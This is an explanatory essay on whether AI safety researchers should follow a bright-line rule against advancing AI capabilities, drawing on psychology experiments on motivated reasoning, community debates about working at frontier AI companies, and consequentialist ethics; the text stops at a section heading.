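# Bright-line rules against advancing AI capabilities as a guard against motivated reasoning

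## What is the proposed rule, and what is it meant to prevent?

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many people in the field believe that the danger grows as the systems become more capable, and that the world would benefit from more time before the most powerful ones arrive. Yet many of them work for the companies that build those systems, and some of their research makes the systems more useful as well as safer. Some of them therefore propose a bright-line rule that safety researchers should never advance AI capabilities, however good the case for an exception looks. They argue that pay, status and the excitement of the work distort people's judgement about which exceptions are good ones. Critics answer that the rule excludes sound judgement as well as unsound, that nobody can say exactly what it covers, and that it forbids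 research on which safety depends.

### An example

Suppose a large AI company offers a safety researcher a job at twice her present salary. She would train a second AI model to criticise the main model's answers, so that its supervisors catch more of its mistakes. The company could also use these criticisms to train the main model to write better code and reason better about hard problems, which is the kind of progress she worries about. She thinks about the offer for a week and finds good reasons to accept: another engineer would do the work if she refused, the gain is small compared with what the company's other teams achieve, supervisors need better tools soon, and somebody who cares about safety ought to be involved in the company's decisions.

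*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do in general, such as reasoning, coding or acting on its own, as distinct from how safely it does them. The *frontier* is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, and a frontier company is one that builds them. The researcher's project is *capabilities-adjacent work*, which is done for safety or other reasons but may also make AI systems more capable or speed their development. The improvement in the main model's coding and reasoning is the project's *capabilities externality*, the gain in general capabilities that safety work produces as a side effect.

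A real parallel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which also helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, later defended the work. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes him as writing that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway and that safety researchers account for a small part of total progress. He added that avoiding the method would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make the change more abrupt when they found out. Conjecture replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so they should not assume that an idea obvious to them is obvious to everyone. It also argued that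 if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did, their small accelerations would add up.

Nothing in this exchange shows that Christiano reasoned badly, and his argument may be correct. But someone with a large stake in the matter could make the same argument as someone with none. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach, usually without her noticing. The researcher in the example wants the salary and would enjoy the problem. If those wishes influenced which reasons came to mind and how hard she tested them, her week of thought would still feel like ordinary deliberation. Rechecking her reasons would not help much, because she would be using the same judgement that produced them.

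A *bright-line rule* allows no exceptions on the merits of a case, and breaches of it are easy to recognise. A speed limit is a bright-line rule, unlike an instruction to drive with reasonable care. The alternative is *case-by-case judgement*, in which a researcher decides on each project or job by estimating its expected effects. Once she adopts a bright-line rule that prohibits a job, her reasons for accepting that job no longer count, whether or not they are sound, so the rule can make her turn down useful work.

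Although Conjecture worries about money and prestige, it does not propose a bright-line rule. It compares speeding up AI with stealing, which most people think is sometimes necessary, though they demand far more evidence than usual before accepting that it is necessary in a particular case. Conjecture says the case for capabilities work should be "overwhelming", but a researcher who adopts this demanding standard must still decide for herself whether her case meets it.

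### Four versions of the rule

Advocates of a prohibition differ widely over how much it should cover. The narrowest version forbids advancing the frontier of AI capabilities directly and on purpose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, asked for this much in 2023. Under this rule the researcher may take the job if her aim really is better oversight and the better coding is a by-product, but she may not join the team whose task is to make the next model as capable as possible.

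Another version of the rule judges research by its effects rather than its purpose. It forbids safety work with a notable capabilities externality, meaning a side effect that advances capabilities. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside defended roughly this standard in a series of essays in 2022. They pointed out that some research improves safety only by making the whole system better, and that such research may be indistinguishable from capabilities research whatever its author intended. They wanted researchers to measure the effect on both safety and capabilities rather than trust their intuition. They also thought the rule excludes less work than it seems to, since whole areas of safety research have little or no such side effect. One is adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Hendrycks and Woodside allowed that advancing capabilities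 might become acceptable if safety research ever became impossible without it. As a bright line, though, the externality rule requires the researcher to decline the project or redesign it so that the criticisms never reach the main model's training.

A rule can also prohibit publication. Tamsin Leake, who works on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), has asked her colleagues to stop publishing ideas and results about AI and to share them only privately with researchers they trust. Capabilities work has far more people and money than alignment work, so she expects public findings to help capabilities more. She also objects to repeating ideas that are already public, because attention spreads them further. Under this rule, the researcher could not describe her method in a paper. Leake would not share such insights with a frontier company either,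 so under her version the researcher could not even report to her employer, and could do little of her job. The rule does permit an experiment that the externality rule forbids, as long as the experimenter tells nobody.

The widest version forbids working for a frontier company at all, even on a safety team. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* bases this more on the workplace than on any particular project. Managers can tell an employee to do research she never signed up for, and a company that looks serious about safety recruits idealistic staff more easily. The essay also argues that working long hours among colleagues on similar pay harms a person's judgment about safety. Others who take this position say that privately resolving to refuse capabilities work does not solve the problem, because most safety research at these companies enables or excuses the building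 of larger models. Under this rule, the researcher in the example declines without needing to examine the project, and looks for similar work at an independent organisation.

These versions differ in how well they would serve as bright lines. A rule about who pays the researcher's salary is one that anyone can check. The narrow rule restricts her least, but it depends on her purpose, which other people cannot see and which she can easily misjudge through motivated reasoning. The externality rule is somewhere in between, and how well it would work depends on whether anyone can measure a capabilities externality accurately enough.

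### Soares's request and its exemption

Soares asked people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. He called the activity highly anti-social, arguing that everyone would die if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, before they understood what they were doing. He did not ask for a permanent halt, and described eventually building AGI as imperative. In the meantime, he suggested other work that he thought was just as much fun, such as finding out why modern AI systems perform so well, preferably among people who commit not to use what they learn to advance the frontier too early.

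The request exempts alignment researchers who cause some gain in capabilities as a regretted side effect. Soares kept this exemption when readers pressed him. He wrote that a good deal of alignment research is probably entangled with capabilities research, and that although some people trade capabilities gains for alignment progress in ways he would not, he was not asking them to stop.

A commenter writing as M. Y. Zuo questioned the point of Soares's request, since no reader would think of himself as the villain and each would claim the exemption for his own work. Another commenter replied that the request still had an audience, because plenty of people see faster AI progress as a benefit and feel no regret about it. A third agreed with Zuo that the qualifications give people a convenient rationalisation for carrying on, but still expected the request to have a substantial effect. Soares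 had already conceded that some people who simply want to do capabilities research will persuade themselves that it is relevant to alignment, but he wrote that many others push the frontier openly and that it seemed worth asking them.

The exemption is a serious defect if the rule is meant to guard against motivated reasoning. Someone who builds capabilities openly and believes in it needs no excuse, but the researcher in the example does. She can use the exemption as one, and whether it applies depends on the question she is least able to judge reliably, which is whether the gain in capabilities is a side effect she regrets or part of what attracts her. But Soares made his request because of the harm he expected, not to guard against motivated reasoning, and a request that reaches only the open cases may still do some good.

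In two further exchanges, people wanted more detail than the request gives. A job-seeker asked whether it covered building web pages for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, working on infrastructure at a weaker AI company, or joining a hedge fund that invests in AI. One reply advised building applications of existing AI and taking no job at a company that advances capabilities, however far the job was from the research, which is close to the employment rule. Another commenter described a plan that would bring AGI somewhat nearer if it failed and would get the world a tenth of the way to an aligned AGI if it worked, with a 20% chance of buying time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. He asked whether the right course was to calculate whether the plan was worthwhile while watching for wishful thinking. This is case-by-case judgement with an added warning. Soares restated whom the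 request was for and did not address the calculation.

### Reasons for having a rule

People who agree on a prohibition may have quite different reasons for it. One reason is self-protection. Someone who cannot trust their own judgement on a question should settle it in advance. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has argued for a prohibition in this way. The argument is about the judgement of the person deciding, so it can succeed even if some of the forbidden projects would have done good, as long as that person cannot reliably tell which.

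A second ground for the rule is that advancing capabilities is wrong in itself. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Deontological Bars?*, mentions an online poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would have good consequences, yet many feel that it is forbidden. The AI safety community uses the term *deontological bar* for a prohibition like this, which holds even when breaking it seems to do more good. Someone who sees capabilities work this way may refuse to do it even if she fully trusts her own reasoning.

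The remaining reason for a bright-line rule is coordination, which is closely related to self-protection, as Alexander's example of assassination shows. A would-be assassin who thinks that killing a bad leader would save lives is probably wrong. Even if he is right, he knows that far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than actually are. He can conclude either that he may be deceiving himself, which is the self-protection reason, or that the only stable arrangement is for everyone to refrain, including the good forecasters, which is the coordination reason.

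When other people ignore the rule, the coordination argument for it may weaken, but the self-protection argument does not. Alexander considers a norm against supporting AI companies and finds it thoroughly broken, given their tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A new supporter would not be betraying anyone, because nobody else is holding back. He concludes that people who work with the companies are not currently violating a bar, though he is uneasy that the same reasoning would let the camp guard take his job. That reasoning doesn't apply to self-protection, because a researcher's salary biases her judgement just as much when ten thousand other people draw one.

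Some proposals rely only on coordination. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes that researchers pledge to leave capabilities work for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier company promise the same. The proposal assumes that many researchers already have concerns but feel powerless to act on them alone, so it treats their judgement as sound. Employees of the AI companies took a similar approach in a July 2026 letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026).

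The reason for having the rule also affects what it should look like. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that working for a dangerous company breaches a bar only if the worker believes the company is likely to cause great harm. That is a reasonable test for blame. One employee who works on capabilities at Anthropic, a frontier company, has written that the work reduces the risk of human extinction on balance, but has about a 25% chance of being a horrible mistake. It would be odd to condemn that person as though the belief were insincere. But the test is useless for self-protection, because motivated reasoning distorts the beliefs about harm that the test relies on. A commenter on the reply made the related point that a rule should apply across many states of belief, including those in which it seems to give the wrong answer.

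Suppose a panel with no stake in the company examined the researcher's project and found that it would do more good than harm. The self-protection argument would lose most of its force, since she would no longer be relying on her own judgement. Someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself would still refuse to do it, and someone who had promised colleagues to abstain might refuse too. Evidence about bias therefore bears most directly on the self-protection argument. No known study has tested such a rule on AI researchers, so the evidence has to come from psychology, other professions and the conduct of AI organisations. The question is whether a safety researcher should commit to never advancing capabilities, instead of judging each project as it comes, and if so, which version of the rule she should adopt. The answer depends on how large the risk of motivated reasoning is and how well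 a fixed rule guards against it.

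## How can pay, status and excitement bend a safety researcher's judgement?

The self-protection argument holds only if wanting a job can make the reasons for taking it look better than they are. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades, mostly in students and in settings far from AI. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) combined their results into an account that researchers still use.

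### How a wish affects a conclusion

Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, distinguished wanting the right answer from wanting a particular answer. People who want the right answer tend to think longer and use better methods, while people who want a particular answer rely on the memories, beliefs and methods most likely to lead them to it. Kunda proposed that the second group try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Having found support for it, they feel objective, and don't notice that they used only part of what they know or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

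The bias starts with what people remember. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to value introversion and others to value extraversion, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and recalled it sooner. In another study, people who had just heard that caffeine was bad for them reported consuming it less often than people who had heard it was good for them. The researcher with the job offer would similarly find it easier to remember safety tools that worked than ones that ended up improving a product.

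What people want to be true can also affect how critically they examine evidence. In an earlier experiment by Kunda, men and women read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but the men's coffee drinking made no such difference. The women who drank a lot had a reason to look for flaws in the article. A safety researcher may likewise be much more critical of an essay that condemns her project than of one that defends it.

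The psychologist Arie Kruglanski held that people with different wishes reason in much the same way but stop at different points. Kunda agreed that this happens, but thought that wishes could also start people on different lines of thought. Greenwald, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1986) argued that scientists sometimes do something similar in the laboratory, revising a procedure until it gives the result their theory predicts and then claiming too much for that result. The researcher in the example had four good reasons to accept after a week of thought. If she stopped because she had enough reasons, she never found out whether a little more thought would have given her reasons to decline.

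Kunda also found that wishes have only a limited effect on beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, people who told somebody else that a boring task was great fun later rated it more favourably, but only at 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. In another, people who endorsed a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it. If safety researchers behave in the same way, one who thinks a project disastrous will still turn it down, however good the salary. Her judgement is most at risk on projects she would narrowly reject if she had nothing to gain.

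Caring about the answer may not protect safety researchers from bias, even though many of them think human survival depends on it. In studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others made fewer mistakes, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. People can also want the truth and a particular answer at the same time. In one study, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, presumably because they wanted to know what the date would be like. But they also rated that person more favourably and were more confident in their ratings.

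### Why weighing safety against speed leaves so much room

Kunda argues that people can reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can justify them, so the bias should be worst where almost anything can be justified. She cites experiments in which people were more prone to think themselves better than average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on traits with a plain meaning, and less prone to do so when the experimenter gave them a specific definition. "Useful for safety" is also vague, so a researcher who wants her project to qualify can choose a meaning that fits.

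The usual defence of capabilities-adjacent work is that it speeds up AI slightly but helps alignment more. To check this in her own case, the researcher would have to estimate several things that nobody knows. Suppose she calculates the benefit by multiplying three figures: how much her critic model improves supervision, the chance that the company uses it for that purpose, and the chance that better supervision arrives in time to matter. She calculates the harm from two more, which are how much the criticisms improve the main model and what share of that improvement nobody else would soon have produced. Say that an impartial estimate puts the benefit at half the harm, so that she should decline. If she raises each of the three figures by 20% and lowers each of the two by 20%, the ratio of benefit to harm grows by a factor of

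1.2³ ÷ 0.8² = 2.7

and the benefit comes out at 1.35 times the harm. No single change is big enough for a colleague to call it unreasonable. Honest errors of the same size would partly cancel, since some would be too high and others too low. Hers all lean the same way.

Researchers do make arguments of this type, and some are sensible. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, a commenter in *Critch on career advice for junior AI x-risk concerned* discussed how getting AI systems to learn from less data, which looks like ordinary capabilities research, could help safety. The commenter expected that teaching an AI system human values would require a dataset about those values, that the dataset would be slow to assemble if the system needed a lot of data, and that developers in a race might then cut corners. Each step is plausible, but someone who simply enjoyed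 working on efficient learning could have made the same argument.

A safety researcher is unlikely to get the repeated proof of error that often leads people to correct a bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, doubted that even litigants learn this way. A litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly, do worse than expected each time, and then blame her own forecasts instead of unfair judges. A safety researcher gets less feedback than a litigant because no court rules on whether her project did more good than harm. Whether AI turns out well or badly, she will still not know what difference she made.

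### Experiments on self-serving judgement

The lawsuit research is among the best evidence that a stake in a question changes how people read about it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual award, which was $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and delay cost both sides money.

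Everyone read the same pages, but half the pairs learned which side they were on before reading and half only afterwards. When people knew their side first, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it later. On average, the motorcyclists predicted an award about $18,600 higher than the drivers did in the first group and about $6,900 higher in the second. Both groups had the same interests at stake when they negotiated, so the difference must come from having had a side while reading. The hypothesis behind the design, according to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), was that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

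The finding seems fairly robust. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), and Spamann (2024), writing on bias among lawyers, counts the result as a replication. Babcock and two colleagues had already reused the case in their 1997 paper, with 49 pairs of business students. Among pairs who only read the case and negotiated, the two sides' predictions differed by almost $22,000 and 35% failed to settle. The other pairs first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case. Their predictions differed by less than $5,000, and only 4% failed to settle. The sample is small, and the students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped for, but the effect is large. The result also counts somewhat against a bright-line rule, since it suggests that people can reduce the bias and still judge the case for themselves.

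When Babcock and her colleagues told participants about the bias, the participants' predictions remained just as biased. They expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found the same pattern with many other biases in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In three surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to bias than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how people tend to do this, and most still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In the last study, people took a test and then judged its value. They recognised that other people favoured tests on which they had done well, but didn't think they were doing so themselves. A safety researcher who has read this research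 may therefore get better at suspecting bias in her colleagues without getting better at noticing her own.

Money has a similar effect to being on one side of a lawsuit. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two products to a client and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned of the commission before they judged the products, and others learned of it after judging them but before giving their advice. Those who knew from the start recommended the product with the commission more often. Both groups could earn the same money, so greed alone doesn't explain the gap. Advisers who had already decided that the other product was better would have had to knowingly go against their own opinion to earn the commission, while those who knew about it first could come to believe that the product that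 earned it was better. The researcher in the example is in the same position as the advisers who knew from the start, because she heard about the salary before she thought about the project.

The participants were mostly students who spent an hour or so on the task and stood to gain a few dollars or some points towards a grade. A safety researcher making a career decision has far more at stake and far more time to think, and it isn't obvious what effect the combination has. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also report signs of the same bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, whose negotiators do this work for a living. People can lean towards a side even when they don't have to argue for it. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people with assigned roles gave their own verdicts on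 a case they believed a judge had already decided. Their verdicts still favoured the side they had been assigned.

The experimenters assigned sides at random, whereas AI researchers choose their employers. Spamann notes that practising lawyers are too optimistic about their own cases, but they have some choice over which side to represent, so their optimism may have come first. Similarly, someone who joins Anthropic because she already thinks its work is beneficial will approve of most of its projects, even if her salary has no effect on her judgement. Critics of the theory of motivated reasoning argued more broadly in the 1970s that people's prior beliefs could explain every supposed case. Random assignment answers this objection in the laboratory, but in AI it is hard to tell a researcher whose job changed her mind from one who took the job because of what she already thought.

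These results are also averages. Stark and Milyavsky pointed out that earlier researchers had not studied whether some people are more susceptible than others, and ran an experiment with 468 law students to test whether those with a strong desire for clear answers are more susceptible. Some safety researchers may well be much less biased than the typical participant, but Pronin's results make it hard to see how a researcher could establish by introspection that she is one of them.

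### Salary, status and excitement

Pay is the motive that critics mention most. At the big AI companies, much of it comes as company shares. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's stock compensation at an average of about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That average covers the whole staff, so it can't be used to compare safety researchers with people who work on capabilities. Shares usually vest, so employees own them only after staying for a set time. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, told Madison Mills of Axios in an interview for *Scoop* (2026) that the first shares there vest after six months.

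Unlike an ordinary salary, equity changes in value with how well the company does. A safety researcher who owns shares gains when the company releases a better model, even if she had no part in it, and loses if regulators stop the release. She therefore has a financial interest in concluding that faster AI progress isn't dangerous, as well as in keeping her job. In the discussion under *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), when asked whether private individuals should invest in AI companies, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore called it hazardous because it ties the company's success to one's own.

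Giving the money away would not entirely solve the problem. A participant in the same discussion listed donations to effective charities among the good reasons for working at an AI company. That may be right, but a researcher who plans to save lives with her salary has a strong, unselfish wish to conclude that the job is harmless. Kunda defined motivation as any wish about the outcome of one's reasoning, which includes unselfish wishes.

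Status affects judgement in less obvious ways. A job at a frontier company impresses people, and it comes with colleagues whose good opinion the researcher will want. Kunda reports an experiment in which people were about to work with a stranger. Those whose reward depended on his performance read his self-description more carefully, and ended up liking him more, than those who would earn their reward alone. A new employee depends on her team in a similar way. If she comes to like and trust her colleagues, as most people would, she may find it harder to believe that they are doing something terrible.

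A researcher can also want status among people who worry about AI. That community respects safety work, so someone whose project mostly advances capabilities has a reason to call it safety work and to believe that it is. This motive is strongest in the people Soares exempted from his request, those who regret the capabilities they produce.

Excitement can bend a researcher's judgement even without the lure of pay or status. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the wartime atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left in late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had given up. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that scientists who had shared his fear but stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. These colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were correct, and thought that the debate about using the bomb could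 wait until after the test. Others argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

His explanation comes from conversations, some of them years after the war, and he had made the opposite choice himself. Still, it shows how curiosity can bias a decision without producing a bad argument. The physicists could keep working without persuading themselves that the bomb was a good idea, because they put the question off until the most interesting part of the work was over. By then the bomb existed. An AI researcher can do the same by putting off the ethics of a training method until she knows whether it works.

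In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people form beliefs about risk, mentions research showing that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by which conclusions they find exciting. In AI, much of the excitement comes from working with the newest models. The AI researcher David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers think they have to be in industry to do this, and that work without such access can feel less relevant. But some company employees report having little more access than academics. The belief that safety research requires a job at a frontier company is convenient for anyone who would love to have one, so it needs careful checking, though it may still be true.

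These motives call for different protections. If a company paid its safety staff in cash, or a researcher refused equity, the financial motive would be weaker but the work would be just as exciting. A rule against taking a salary from a frontier company also would not cover an independent researcher who advances capabilities at home because she enjoys it.

Some researchers at AI companies expect to align AI with ordinary machine learning methods, and critics suspect they believe this because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. Their defenders fairly reply that this suspicion is selective, since theoretical alignment research at a nonprofit is also enjoyable, and the people who do it have a motive to believe that ordinary methods will fail. Campaigners for a pause would also find it painful to discover that the danger was small. Motivated reasoning can therefore distort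 judgement in either direction, but a bright-line rule against advancing capabilities corrects only for the bias towards advancing them. That is probably the bias to worry about for a safety researcher with an offer from a frontier company, but it may not be for a committed opponent of the companies.

### Do safety researchers rationalise their work?

The evidence about AI researchers in particular is testimony. Nobody has measured how much pay, status or excitement shifts a safety researcher's judgement. An experiment could follow the model of the lawsuit study by having researchers read about a project and estimate its effects on safety and capabilities. Half would learn before estimating that a job on the project was open to them, and half would learn afterwards. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the size of the bias is a guess, and it could be anything from negligible to overwhelming.

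Elmore thinks this pressure is overwhelming. In her post, she tells people who work at frontier companies in the hope of making them safer that they are deluded and should quit. She accepts that the plan made sense when the companies were small enough for a few employees to influence their culture. Now that ChatGPT has made AI enormously profitable, she argues, one person joining a company of a thousand will not influence it, and "the influence goes entirely the other way." Many safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Elmore is most concerned that people in the movement avoid criticising the companies because they have signed agreements, hope for jobs there or trust friends who already have them.

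Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in the same movement, replied that the advice was at least overstated and probably harmful if taken literally. The claim that everyone who joins becomes corrupt did not match what he had seen, and he asked Elmore what had led her to it and how the corruption shows itself. He thought that seeing an employee as a villain's henchman could help people notice things, but he objected to presenting this as the deep truth of the situation. He also thought that people who want jobs in AI policy face stronger political pressures to stay silent than those who deal with the companies. If that pressure is a problem, he thought some people should keep their distance, but he did not see why everyone should. Working at a company can also give people expertise and a better platform from which to warn the public.

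Cotton-Barratt's question about how corruption shows itself is important because Elmore's position leaves an employee no way to defend herself. If she concludes that her job does good, Elmore can take that conclusion as a symptom of corruption. Elmore may still be right, since a biased person would say the same thing. But the accusation fits honest and self-deceived employees equally well, so nobody can use it alone to work out how many of each there are. Another commenter, writing as Jason, put the claim in a testable form. He suggested that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their beliefs, and overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. He suspected that almost everyone thinks of themselves as a net influencer, which can't be true of everyone.

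The safety researcher Andrew Critch had earlier been uneasy about advising people who care about AI safety to go into capabilities research, except as training for junior researchers. He mainly feared that they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies would then fill with people who were "concerned about safety", and everyone would feel reassured although nobody was solving the problem. This worried him more than the risk that they would speed AI up or fail to change their companies.

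Critch based this on scientists he had met who cared about climate change. Some studied the roots of an obscure tree, and when he asked how this would help, they either didn't know or gave him a long chain of things that might help with other things. He contrasted them with scientists who had estimated their own chances of finding a bacterium that could remove carbon from the air. Asking researchers for such an estimate is a reasonable test, and it catches people who have never thought about the question. It is less likely to catch a motivated reasoner who has thought about it a great deal, because she will have a favourable estimate ready.

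Critics who advise engineers against joining any frontier company add an explanation that depends little on individual psychology. They argue that a company under pressure to produce better models will support the safety research that helps with the next model and neglect the rest. Even tests for dangerous abilities can become targets that product teams try to score well on. A researcher might judge every project impartially and still find after a few years that most of her work had advanced capabilities, because those projects got the staff and computing power. If the critics are right, better judgement about each project would not prevent this, but a rule about where to work might.

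Coxon's case points the other way, at least on money. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His resignation shows that a person can give up a large reward because of what he believes about the risk, but pretraining is capabilities work, so he is not an example of a safety researcher who recognised their own excuses. One resignation also can't show how many others stayed because of the reward, or how long he would have stayed without it.

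In the text of his announcement in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (2026), he said that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the danger, and that people at Anthropic understand it well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. He urged researchers not to keep their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway. He told Mills that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pressing ahead. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors.

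A motivated reasoner would be expected to give these justifications, but they might also be correct, since a more careless company might well replace one that stopped. At least one senior colleague did not defend the company's record. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. He would hardly have written that if his job had biased him towards thinking that everything was under control. But the job may still have biased his view of whether he should be working there, which is the question the proposed rule is meant to settle.

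## Why would someone who judges acts by their results follow a rule without exceptions?

Many safety researchers judge their work by its results, especially those who came to the field through effective altruism. If one of them follows a rule and turns down a project that would have done good, she seems to be betraying her own principles. Philosophers have debated this kind of case for more than a century, usually using promises and lies as examples. Most of those who judge acts by results now think people should decide by rules, but few think the rules should have no exceptions.

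### Two theories and a third position

*Act consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. *Rule consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. An act consequentialist thinks it is right to break a promise whenever doing so would do even slightly more good than keeping it, after counting the damage to trust. A rule consequentialist thinks this is usually wrong, because a society does better when its members accept a rule against breaking promises.

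People who judge acts by their results usually mean expected results, since nobody knows in advance how an act will turn out. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of doing 5 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 3 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2, so it is barely worth doing, and it would not be worth doing if the true chance of success were 37%.

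Philosophers separate the *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes an act right, from the *decision procedure*, which is how a person should decide what to do. Someone can accept act consequentialism as the criterion and still decide by rules, if that leads to better results than working out the consequences of each act. Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that consequentialists almost never recommend calculation as the normal way to make moral decisions, and gives several reasons. People rarely know all their options or how likely each outcome is, and finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry. When they stand to gain, they underestimate the harm to others, which is a general form of the self-protection argument. And if everyone decided this way, nobody could rely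 on a promise, though some philosophers doubt that trust would suffer so much.

R. M. Hare developed a version of this position in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished an intuitive level of thought, at which people follow simple principles out of habit, from a critical level, at which they choose those principles by their consequences. Peter Railton describes a similar outlook in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (1984). His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to live the life that does the most good but is not committed to any particular way of making decisions. Railton's example is Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her, without asking each time whether a stranger needs his help more. Juan thinks the world is better when people can have such marriages, and he would live differently if he could not defend his way of life morally.

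A safety researcher who judges acts by their results could follow a ban on capabilities work without weighing up each offer. She would drop the ban if she came to believe that following it did more harm than good. She could reconsider it once a year, say, but not in the week when an offer arrives, because then she would in effect be judging that offer.

Act consequentialists can also recommend different rules to different people. As Hooker points out, they think each person should adopt the procedure that works best when she uses it, while rule consequentialists look for one set of rules for everybody. A researcher with unusually impartial judgement might therefore do better without the ban. But Pronin and her colleagues found that people are poor at recognising their own biases, so a researcher who believes she is the exception has little reason to trust that belief.

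### When breaking the rule really would do more good

Hooker illustrates the differences with a small lie. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, nobody saw you, and the truth will annoy her. Suppose that lying would do more good than telling the truth, even after you allow for the chance that she finds out.

Suppose a lie would have better results than the truth, and no disaster is at stake. An act consequentialist who decides by calculation lies and believes that lying is right. A rule consequentialist tells the truth and believes that this is right, because the best set of rules forbids lying in such cases. Someone who judges each act by its results but decides by following rules also tells the truth, but has to admit that it was the wrong act.

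Hooker finds this combination awkward, because it condemns an act that the person chose by the recommended method. Act consequentialists answer by separating three questions: whether the act was best, whether the method was best, and whether anyone deserves blame. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), J. J. C. Smart describes a man who sees somebody drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, dives in without stopping to think, and saves Adolf Hitler. Smart holds that the rescue was wrong but that we should praise the rescuer, because praise encourages a disposition that usually does good.

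The combination sounds less odd if "wrong" means only that a better option was available. Suppose the researcher with the job offer follows the ban, but her critic model would have done more good than harm. Her choice was wrong in this sense, but her colleagues can still approve of how she made it. She knew the ban would sometimes make her miss a better option, and she could follow it without believing that every project she refuses is harmful.

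For someone who judges acts by their results, a rule without exceptions can be worth following even if her own judgement would usually have been right. Hooker imagines two decision procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. The first produces 990 acts that are the best available and 10 that are disastrous. The second produces acts that are all slightly worse than the best available, but it may well do more good overall. An act consequentialist therefore has reason to adopt a ban on capabilities work if her own judgement would occasionally lead to disaster and little is lost by giving up the projects it rules out.

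### Rule worship

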